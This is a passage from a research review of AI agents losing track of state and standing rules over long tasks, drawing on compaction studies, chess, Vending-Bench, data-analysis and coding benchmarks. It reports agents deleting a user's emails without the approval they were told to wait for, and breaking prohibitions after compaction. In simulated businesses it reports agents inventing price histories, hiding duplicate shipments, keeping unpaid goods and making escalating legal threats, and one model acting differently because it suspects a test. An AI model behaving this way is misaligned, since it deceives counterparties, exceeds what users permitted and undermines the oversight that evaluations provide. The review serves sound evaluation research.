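The first system keeps every version of a fact, so it often retrieves an old one. The second keeps the latest values but loses nearly everything that never changed. Zhu and colleagues stress that no memory system did best on every measure, though the newer models came close when they managed their own notes. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the figures in the last row were 1%, 3 points and 4%. Outdated notes therefore seem avoidable, at least when the history is short enough to fit in a modern context window.

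Facts that the agent had to derive from a series of changes were harder, such as a value before its last change or the number of times it had changed. Models got these wrong more often as the changes accumulated, even with the full history in context. The locks in the archive are facts of this kind. Zhu and colleagues also found that direct questions overstate reliability. Accuracy was lower when the agent had to use a stored fact in a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym, and most of the wrong replies still looked complete.

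### Whether rules survive a summary

An agent that needs a lock value can notice that it is missing. The agent can carry on with the job without a prohibition, so nothing in the work alerts it when one is missing.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each episode stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, moved on to other work, and ended with a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. With the whole conversation in context, no model broke a rule in 189 episodes. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule had been stated, they did what it would have banned in 47% of episodes.

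Chen's follow-up tests support the explanation that the summaries had left out the rule. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes after a summary that omitted it, and in none after the same summary with the rule put back. In a test of three models, violations did not increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which compaction leaves intact. Violations rose most, by 50 points, for rules specific to a company. They rose by only 6 points for rules that models often follow anyway because of their training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

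How often agents broke the rule depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. Agents broke it in 7% to 13% of episodes with summaries by GLM-5.1, and in 33% to 93% with summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. Chen concludes that the summarizer rather than the agent drives the failure. But the agent also matters, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate was 93% for a DeepSeek agent and 33% for a Claude agent.

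These summaries were deliberately short, so the results overstate the problem for a harness that allows longer ones. As Chen cut the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted rules into conversations and agent records of about 100,000 tokens or more, then compacted these histories with several methods. On average, the methods kept 17% of the rules. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of history. The hardest histories joined about 128 separate chats end to end, so a summarizer could reasonably have treated a rule from the first chat as obsolete, even though its wording covered the rest of the session. But rules that were already part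 of real coding tasks did little better, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment prompted by an incident that Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, described on X in February 2026. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to "confirm before acting", but it began quickly deleting her inbox. In the experiment, an agent built on gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for the user's approval before deleting any. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

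The summary dropped the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule (8%). The difference is large, but the sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the "continue" message, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent runs would. The lost rule also does not explain every deletion. When the user restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, perhaps because it took the request to continue as approval.

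Salle and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. In ProgramBench, agents spend up to six hours rebuilding an existing program from scratch. Three rules forbid them from copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. The summary prompt calls for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Even so, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

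Across all models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 after the first compaction to 1.93 after the tenth. Some of that rise probably occurs because the later summaries come mostly from models that lose more rules. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run, while GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28.

Agents rarely broke the rules that were missing from their summaries. Salle and colleagues checked, for each summary and each rule, whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. They excluded runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first summary, to avoid counting earlier cheating as an effect of compaction. Agents broke a missing rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a preserved one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. All 26 violations were of the internet ban, which agents broke in 1.8%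 of cases when it was missing and 0.9% when it was preserved. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the agent had broken a rule before any compaction, so a lost rule can't explain those.

This result doesn't contradict Chen's, because the denominators differ. Each of Chen's episodes ended with a request to break the rule. Most of the ProgramBench cases may have contained no opportunity to break it, since an agent fixing a test has little reason to go online. The rate per opportunity could therefore be much higher than the 0.6% rate per case.

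Salle and colleagues came closer to measuring a rate per opportunity, using records of real coding sessions. The summaries in those sessions kept 81% of 269 user instructions. They lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Among instructions that became relevant again, agents broke 29% of those the summary had dropped (7 of 24) and 19% of those it had kept (26 of 137). A study would need about 280 instructions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

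## Evidence from games and simulated businesses

Chess avoids two problems that arise in real coding work: a given instruction seldom becomes relevant again, and deciding whether an agent broke it can take judgement. In chess, an agent can break the rules on any turn, so a single game provides dozens of tests. The rules are exact, the moves so far determine the position completely, and a short program can check whether a move is legal.

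A model may make an illegal move because it has the position wrong, or because it has the position right but misapplies a rule, for instance by ignoring a check. Early moves are also unusually easy, because the standard openings appear many times in the training data. Later positions are mostly new, so a model could make more illegal moves as a game goes on without having lost track of anything.

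### Chess results that seem to conflict

GPT-4o got much worse at reconstructing the board as games grew longer. Harang and colleagues tested this with 10,000 chess games from Lichess, cut off after 5 to 50 moves. The chance that four random legal moves on GPT-4o's board were also legal on the true board fell from about 60% for the shortest games to about 1.5% for the longest.

Errors that accumulate at a constant rate are enough to explain the fall in GPT-4o's score. If every five moves cut the score to 60% of its previous value, fifty moves would bring it down to 0.6^10, or 0.6%, which is slightly below the measured score. The fall therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o handled the fiftieth move less accurately than the fifth.

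In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) found that a model made more errors as complete games went on, even though it saw the current board at every turn. Joshi used a variant of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king starts as the Regent, but each player can secretly pass the role to another piece. At every turn, the model had to choose a move and give probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted illegal moves 1.2% of the time in its first 25 moves of a game, 4.5% in the next 25 and 20.0% after that.

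The last figure is uncertain. Joshi counts 39 turns in that group, but 20.0% of 39 isn't a whole number, so the rate must have a different denominator. If it was 8 out of 40, the 95% interval would run from about 10% to 35%, and it would be wider if the illegal attempts came from only a few games.

Joshi also ran a control in which the same model played ordinary chess, with the same request for probabilities. Between the first 25 moves and the next 25, the share of replies with both a valid move and a valid set of probabilities fell from 85.6% to 47.8% in the variant and from 85.8% to 65.7% in ordinary chess. More than half of the decline therefore occurs even when nothing is hidden. Joshi attributes that part to the growing context, but the positions also become less familiar, and the control doesn't separate the two causes.

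In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), the trend went the other way. Thirteen language models played more than 800 games, mostly against one another, and illegal moves became rarer as the games went on:

| Moves played | Illegal moves | Replies without a usable move |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | 5.38% | 7.91% |
| 40–80 | 3.18% | 6.71% |
| 80–120 | 1.90% | 5.96% |
| 120–160 | 1.41% | 5.83% |
| over 160 | 1.79% | 3.69% |

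The rate of illegal moves also fell as pieces left the board, from 5.48% with 24 or more pieces to 1.60% with fewer than 12. Liu and colleagues attribute this to endgames being simpler. That is probably part of the explanation, since when positions are grouped by number of legal moves, the rate was highest, at 4.83%, in those with more than 30. But the rate was higher with fewer than ten legal moves (2.73%) than with ten to twenty (2.09%), perhaps because a player with very few legal moves is often in check, when most ordinary-looking moves are illegal. The number of legal moves is also unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the rate after move 80 was below 2.09%, the lowest rate in any of these groups.

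Survivorship probably explains some of the rest. A model that couldn't produce a legal move forfeited the game, so the models most prone to illegal moves supplied few late moves. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct lost 31 games, 28 of them by forfeit, after an average of four moves. Most models also received a list of the legal moves at each turn, which made their games much longer. Without the list, DeepSeek-V3 lost 14 games, all by forfeit, after an average of 11 moves. With the list, it drew 92 games, averaging 87 moves. The late rows of the table therefore come disproportionately from models that only had to copy a move from a list.

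Joshi's result doesn't have this problem, because it comes from one model playing one fixed opponent. The rise from 1.2% to 4.5% is the best evidence in these studies that a model can become less reliable during a game while it can see the board. But the result covers only one small, inexpensive model, and games that reach move 50 may differ from those that end sooner.

### Showing or hiding the board

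ChessArena includes a better-controlled comparison. Liu and colleagues gave models the same 1,000 positions in two forms, once with the board displayed and once "blindfold", with only the moves that led to it. In the terms of the opening section, the state was displayed in one case and derivable in the other. These are the shares of legal moves when the models had no list to choose from:

| Model | Board displayed | Blindfold |
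|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The first four models reason before they answer, and all of them did worse without the board. They also did worse after longer games. The blindfold histories averaged 94 messages. For o3, the average was 88 messages when the history ended in a legal move and 129 when it ended in an illegal one. For DeepSeek-R1, the averages were 72 and 112. As in the test of GPT-4o, a longer history has more moves to apply, so these results are evidence that reconstructing the board is hard, but not that the models' accuracy per move declines.

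GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without a separate reasoning stage, made at least as many legal moves blindfold as with the board. GPT-4.1's result probably doesn't reflect good tracking, because Liu and colleagues found that it often just moved the piece it had moved last. A model can do that without knowing the rest of the board, since the conversation states where that piece landed. GPT-4.1 also chose worse moves blindfold, picking one of the three best in 20.2% of positions, compared with 29.3% when the board was displayed.

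When Liu and colleagues asked models to reconstruct the board in 100 blindfold positions, DeepSeek-R1 got 5 right and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got 1. These scores understate what the models knew, since both made legal moves in over 40% of blindfold positions. The models often made mistakes in the move counter at the end of the standard notation for a chess position, which doesn't affect where the pieces can go. Some replies also repeated the same moves over and over.

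A model can fail often even when it has no history to lose track of. In *LLM CHESS*, every move is a new conversation. The model can ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but it doesn't see the earlier moves. Failures to follow the instructions ended 71.9% of games for models without reasoning and 24.4% for reasoning models. Games averaged about 37 moves for the first group and 47 for the second, so the risk per move was roughly 1.9% and 0.5%. Because a small risk at each move, unrelated to losing track, can end this many games, a high share of unfinished games doesn't by itself show that models lost track.

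When *LLM CHESS* added the earlier moves to the prompt, the two models it tested this way scored higher. Counting each draw as half a win, Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini's from 73.3% to 76.7%. Each condition had 30 games, so both changes could be chance.

Legal moves are even weaker evidence of state tracking when part of the state is hidden. In a pilot for Joshi's study, DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning switched off never attempted an illegal move, but only 3.8% of its replies contained usable probabilities for the hidden Regent. Joshi concludes that the model was not tracking the board. The figure doesn't establish this, because a reply can be badly formatted even when the model's belief is correct. It does show that the model's legal moves give no information about what it believed.

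Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did state its beliefs, but when it captured a piece that it had rated more than 50% likely to be the Regent, it was right in only 1 of 62 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8. No method that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracking program, predicted the Regent's location reliably better than an even guess. The models therefore can't be faulted for failing to find the Regent, but they were wrong to be confident about something they had no way of knowing. An agent that is similarly overconfident about a hidden file lock will see no reason to check it.

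None of these chess studies included a model from the GPT-6 generation. The best older models had already closed much of the gap, judging by o3's result of 98.0% with the board displayed.

### Vending machines and missing deliveries

A simulated business is closer to real work than chess is. It runs for months of simulated time, and the agent has to decide when to check the state. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent ran a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It found suppliers, ordered goods by email, set prices and sent an assistant to restock the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent could read only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it had several tools for storing notes.

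Most failures began when the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. After an order, the supplier emailed the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent acted as if the goods were already there, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the assistant to restock, and the assistant reported that there was nothing to stock. Waiting a few hours or checking the inventory again would have solved the problem, but many agents concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

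In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It had also misremembered the rule for when the business would fail, as ten days without sales instead of ten days without paying the fee. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and spent the rest of the run sending the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that were by then in storage. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary text instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

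These runs produced hundreds of bad steps, but counting them would greatly overstate how often the agents misread the state, because most of them followed from one early mistake about a delivery. An agent could, in principle, recover from that mistake. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared that its business had failed by message 245. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, and it went back to selling.

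Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context was not the cause. They compared the average day on which each model's 30,000 tokens filled up with the average day on which its sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. This is weak evidence because the correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped after 25 days although its context took 111 days to fill. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't establish a cause, because a model that uses few messages per day will both fill its context and stop selling on a later day.

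The results for individual models are more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped 24 days before its context filled, so lost text can't explain its typical failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context filled. Its context had stopped growing by then, which is evidence against length as the cause, but the harness was still dropping old messages every day, and the agent may have needed one of them. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different context limits. It did worse with 30,000 tokens than with 10,000, and worse still with 60,000, but they ran each setting only five times and the results varied widely.

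Results varied widely between runs for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and goods at the end of a run, well above the $844 of the one person who tried the task, but in its worst run it sold nothing. All these models are now old, and their scores are mainly useful as a record of how agents failed in early 2025.

### What profit measures

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, extends the task to a full simulated year and 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers can now cheat or go bankrupt, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three newer models that Andon Labs tested in September. GPT-6 Sol ended the year with $14,428 on average, close to the $15,515 of the leader, GPT-6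 Astra. Grok 4.7 ended with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, about $1,900 less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign that their performance degrades. In the original benchmark, by contrast, every model's sales eventually stopped in at least some runs. Part of the improvement is due to Vending-Bench 2 itself, which gives agents better tools for notes and reminders and a clearer explanation of the scoring.

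Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. But that gap doesn't measure lost state, because profit also depends on skills that have little to do with tracking state.

Suppose two agents sell the same drink for $2. The first pays $0.80 a can but loses track of its deliveries and leaves the machine empty one day in five. The second never runs out but pays $1.40 a can. If they sell equally many cans on the days they have stock, the first earns $0.96 for every $0.60 that the second earns, before the daily fee. That is 60% more, despite its worse tracking. Andon Labs lists finding good prices as the other trait that the top models share.

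Dishonesty can raise the balance too. In the September runs, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent has to know what it ordered and what arrived before it can conceal a duplicate, so Grok's policy is, if anything, a sign that an agent can track state accurately and still behave badly.

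A low balance can be equally misleading. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model suspected throughout the year that it was in a test, and it recalled from the original paper that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, but none of this suggests that it forgot what was in its machine.

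The logs of such a simulation could provide a more direct measure. Each time the agent tries to restock, it may be acting on a wrong belief about deliveries, and the simulator tracks what is in storage. An investigator could calculate the share of restocking attempts that involve goods not yet delivered, and compare the first month with the last. Because the agent can avoid these errors by restocking less often, the investigator would also have to report how often the machine was empty.

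### Long games with unknown rules

Models have improved quickly at ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% with the standard test setup, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In ARC Prize's results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

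A model can't play such games well if it constantly loses track of the situation, so these scores show that language models can keep track of it. They don't give an error rate per step, though, and they also depend on the ability to discover rules and plan. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, so the software around the model matters a great deal. Lencevicius's comparison of summaries and deletion on four of these games, described in the previous section, supports the same conclusion.

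Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 but ranked only twelfth in Vending-Bench 2, so a high score in one long game is a poor guide to performance in another. It is an even poorer guide to whether an agent will obey a prohibition. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent's instructions state that only its bank balance counts. An investigator could test a standing rule by forbidding orders above $200 without approval, letting suppliers offer discounts on larger orders, and comparing how often the agent accepts one without approval in January and in December.

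## Evidence from data analysis and coding

In data analysis, the agent has to keep earlier states available as well as the current one, because the user may change a definition, try an alternative and later ask for results under the original. In a chess game or a vending machine task, the agent only has to track the current state.

### An analysis that keeps changing

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of 68 tasks, with 2,225 turns in total, built from notebooks on the data-science site Kaggle. Each turn is one user request, and the agent can take up to 40 steps of reasoning and code before it answers. Variables and tables from earlier turns stay available, as in an analyst's own notebook.

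Requests can depend on earlier ones in several ways. An update changes a definition from then on, for instance by raising the cutoff for a "high-activity user" from 10 sessions to 20. A what-if request changes the cutoff for that turn only, perhaps to 5 sessions. A rollback is a request for results under an earlier version. On average, a request depends directly on 2.9 earlier turns, the farthest about 11 turns back. Xu and colleagues also deleted some reminders of earlier filters and definitions, so the agent has to find these in the history.

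One task is a 36-turn search for promising markets in Netflix data. By turn 12, the agent has given each market a score, and a later request introduces a penalty for markets that rely heavily on a few directors. Turn 18 tries out a different cutoff for long films, which must not affect later turns. Turn 24 takes the current top markets from turn 23 and asks about their scores before the penalty. Suppose the user wants the top two, and the scores are as follows (the markets and numbers are invented):

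| Market | Score at turn 12 | Penalty | Current score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80 | 15 | 65 |
| Japan | 74 | 2 | 72 |
| Spain | 70 | 1 | 69 |

The correct answer is Japan with 74 and Spain with 70. An agent that rolls back the whole analysis will choose India and Japan, which led at turn 12. An agent that doesn't roll back at all will report 72 and 69. At turn 25, the current scores apply again unless the user says otherwise.

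### Why accuracy falls during an analysis

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 48.45%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 41.56%, Kimi K2.6 39.72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31.97%. Between the first and last tenth of a task, accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points.

This fall could occur even if the agents tracked the analysis equally well throughout. The scoring compares each answer with a fixed reference, so one wrong table can make many later answers wrong. Suppose an agent handles each turn correctly 94% of the time when the earlier results are right, and every turn depends on all the turns before it. Over 33 turns, the average length of a task, its accuracy would average 41%, matching the five models' mean. It would fall from 88% in the first three turns to 14% in the last three, a drop of 75 points. Real requests don't depend on every earlier turn, so inherited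 errors would cause a smaller drop, but they could still explain the entire 47-point fall.

Later requests may also be harder. Accuracy was lower on requests that drew on more earlier turns, and late requests have more turns to draw on. Across the models, accuracy was 44.4% on requests that set up something new, 32.2% on updates, 28.5% on what-if requests and 22.2% on rollbacks. Xu and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to revise and restore a state. They may be right, but rollbacks probably also come later than set-up requests and build on more earlier errors, since a user can only return to an earlier version after creating one.

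The agents also took about four fewer steps per turn late in a task than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents explored and checked less. The agents may also have needed less new code by then.

Xu and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, label 3,207 wrong answers. It attributed between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of each model's failures to "long-horizon" errors. The largest group of these were cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current turn correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Such errors carry an earlier mistake forward and don't by themselves show that the agent lost track, so the 52–69% can't be read as the share of failures in which it did. The second large group, in which the agent chose, updated or restored the wrong version, is better evidence of lost state. Forgetting a convention from earlier in the task was less common.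 The labels seem fairly reliable, since people who labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time.

An investigator could separate the explanations by giving the agent the same late request after three different histories:

| History before the request | Possible reasons for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The agent's own turns and results | inherited errors, poor tracking, a hard request |
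| The same turns with every result corrected | poor tracking, a hard request |
| Only the correct results that the request needs | a hard request |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows would measure the effect of inherited errors, and the difference between the last two would measure how much accuracy agents lose when they have to find the right version in a long history. A matched-depth design would show whether this loss grows during a task.

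Xu and colleagues ran one experiment that interfered with the state, clearing GPT-5.4's variables and tables once during each task but leaving the conversation in place. After the reset, its answers improved slightly on tasks where it had done badly without one, but got much worse on tasks where it had done well. They infer that a reset removes errors from a flawed analysis but destroys useful work in a sound one.

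Chance could produce part of this pattern. They sorted the tasks by the original run's accuracy on the same turns they then used to compare it with the reset run. A task with an unlucky original run will tend to do better on any second run, and a task with a lucky one will tend to do worse. Comparing the original run with a second run that had no reset would show how much of the pattern remains without one.

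The harness also affected the scores. On a sample of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 57.0% in the benchmark's own simple harness and 65.6% in Codex, where it ran with high reasoning effort.

### Labelling failures as forgetting

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, from April 2026, assigns failures to forgetting more directly. It covers agents built on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 that used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. A judge model sorted their failures into seven categories:

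- environment, when conditions change or the agent doesn't notice a change
- instruction, when the task is ambiguous or the agent misunderstands it
- false assumption
- planning error
- history error accumulation, when later steps build on an early mistake
- memory limitation, when information no longer fits in the agent's memory
- catastrophic forgetting, when the agent stops applying an earlier constraint

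The paper concludes that planning errors and memory-related failures such as forgetting dominate long tasks. Its figures support the claim about planning errors, which account for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's, but not the claim about forgetting. Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together account for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures, and memory limitation alone accounts for 18.3%, so forgetting accounts for at most 2.5%. For Claude, the corresponding figures are 6.6% and 2.2%, so forgetting accounts for at most 4.4%.

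Other figures in the paper don't match these. Weighted by the number of failures, the three categories make up about 15% of the total, but the main text gives 27.5%. One caption also lists GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the models.

The categories overlap as well. In the paper's table of examples, forgetting means the agent ignores a constraint that is still in its context, and memory limitation means the information has dropped out. A larger context window might fix memory limitation but not forgetting. However, the paper's longer definition of forgetting also includes constraints that have scrolled out of context. In two of the sample failures, an agent reads the total of a cancelled order and then leaves the page without reporting it. The paper attributes one to accumulated errors and the other to the agent no longer retaining the total.

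Two experts labelled 40 of the failures and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The judge model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84, so the judge may have reproduced one person's interpretation of the categories. If forgetting causes at most about 3% of failures, a random sample of 40 would contain about one example, so neither kappa is good evidence of how reliable the forgetting label is.

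### Rules in project files

For a coding agent, the state includes the contents of the files, which tests are failing, and earlier design decisions, such as how the program stores its data. The agent can reread the files and rerun the tests, but design decisions are harder to recover because the code often shows the choice without the reason for it. Many projects put their standing rules in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding tools can load at the start of each session.

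McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code followed a rule to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A program can check this rule exactly. The study covered 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the sessions with the rule produced 14,381 functions. In the sessions without the rule, no function had the comment. In the standard condition with the rule, 32.3% of functions lacked it. Making the configuration file longer (up to 500 lines), moving the rule within it, adding more files or contradicting the rule in another file made no detectable difference.

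Compliance did change within sessions. On average, the odds that a function carried the comment fell by 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, compliance of 80% would drop to 69% ten functions later. The trend depended heavily on the task. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system, but the odds fell by 17% per function when it built an analytics dashboard. That would take compliance from 80% to 39% over ten functions.

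The type of file explains some of the pattern. Compliance stayed high in functions for pages and layouts but fell in functions for components, the reusable parts of a page. On the dashboard task, the comment appeared in 98% of component functions among the first three functions, 66% among functions 4 to 15, and 14% among functions 16 to 23.

This is good evidence that an agent can follow a rule less often as it works. Leaving the comment out of one function doesn't make the next one wrong, so accumulation can't explain the decline. The sessions had a median of only 14 turns, so the rule had probably not dropped out of the context. But late component functions may differ from early ones, and functions without the comment stayed in the history and could have encouraged more omissions through self-conditioning. McMillan found the trend while exploring the data and says it needs independent replication.

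In real projects, agents seem to disregard many rules from the start. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of rule files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 projects. Automatically generated scripts checked whether each commit followed the instructions that applied to it. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions were sharply split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed.

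Such a split makes an average compliance rate misleading. If an agent always follows six of ten rules and never follows the other four, its compliance is 60% at every point in every session. Restarting the agent won't help, but rewriting the four rules or enforcing them with software might. Commits record only the finished work, so a rule would count as followed even if an automatic check enforced it before the commit.

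An agent may also never read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' policies about AI-generated contributions. Without help, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. They sometimes complied with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Codex with GPT-5.5 disclosed it 40% of the time, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 37% of the time. The agents never complied with rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it off.

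When the prompt quoted the prohibition word for word, three of the four agents still never refused, and GPT-5.5 refused 10% of the time, so not knowing the rule can't be the whole explanation. Quoting the prohibition had a much larger effect on disclosure, which rose to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. All of these failures can occur without a long session, so they shouldn't count as evidence that agents forget rules over time.

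Real coding sessions can supply better evidence about forgetting. *ContextEcho* (2026) copies 57 long Claude Code and Codex CLI sessions at several points, including before and after compaction, and tests whether a model in each copy departs from its usual manner as an assistant. It finds that even frontier models can do so after a long session, and that a single reminder restores the usual manner in nearly all cases. An investigator could study project rules in the same way by giving each copy the same small task with an opportunity to break a rule.

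### Building on its own code

A coding agent that starts a new session still inherits the code from earlier ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend their own programs, using 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then more complex search patterns, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it.

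None of the 15 models solved any problem completely. GPT-5.5 did best, but its code passed all the tests at only 14.8% of checkpoints. These include tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Counting only the tests for the current specification raises GPT-5.5's figure to 28.1%. The core tests cover features stated in the specification. Across all models, the share of checkpoints that passed them fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem.

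Every checkpoint starts with a fresh context, so a growing conversation can't explain this fall. The agent's earlier code may make new features harder to add, or the later specifications may be harder. Orlanski and colleagues never replaced the agent's code with a reference solution, because they wanted to measure the effect of the agent's early decisions. To separate that effect from the difficulty of the specifications, an investigator could have the same agent attempt a late checkpoint twice, once from its own code and once from a well-designed program with the same features.

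They also measured how the code itself changed. Their measure of "erosion" gives each function a mass,

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

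That is close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' code. The average for 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per checkpoint as per human commit. That comparison is less informative, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change very little in a large one.

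Erosion can rise without the agent losing track of anything, because an agent that accurately tracks what its code does may still add another branch to an overgrown function. But complicated code makes it harder for the agent to work out the program's state from its files in the next session.

A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also lowered the share of checkpoints that passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt had a lasting effect on the level of erosion, but erosion still rose during most problems, and only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish.

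These results look poor beside GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about one working week, mentioned in the opening section. Part of the difference comes from the models, since the newest ones in *SlopCodeBench* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another part comes from the standard of success. METR's headline figure requires success only half the time, whereas *SlopCodeBench* counts a problem as solved only if every hidden test passes at every checkpoint.

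It isn't clear how much newer models would improve on *SlopCodeBench*. From GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, the share of checkpoints that passed every test rose from 9.7% to 14.8%, and erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the share fell from 9.2% to 8.2%, and erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

An agent that can finish a week's work must either keep track of the program well enough to do so or notice and repair its mistakes. We can't tell from its success whether it followed the project's rules. McMillan's comment rule would be easy to add to such a task, and we could then measure how often a newer model still follows it after several hundred functions.

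## Whether standing rules hold during tool use

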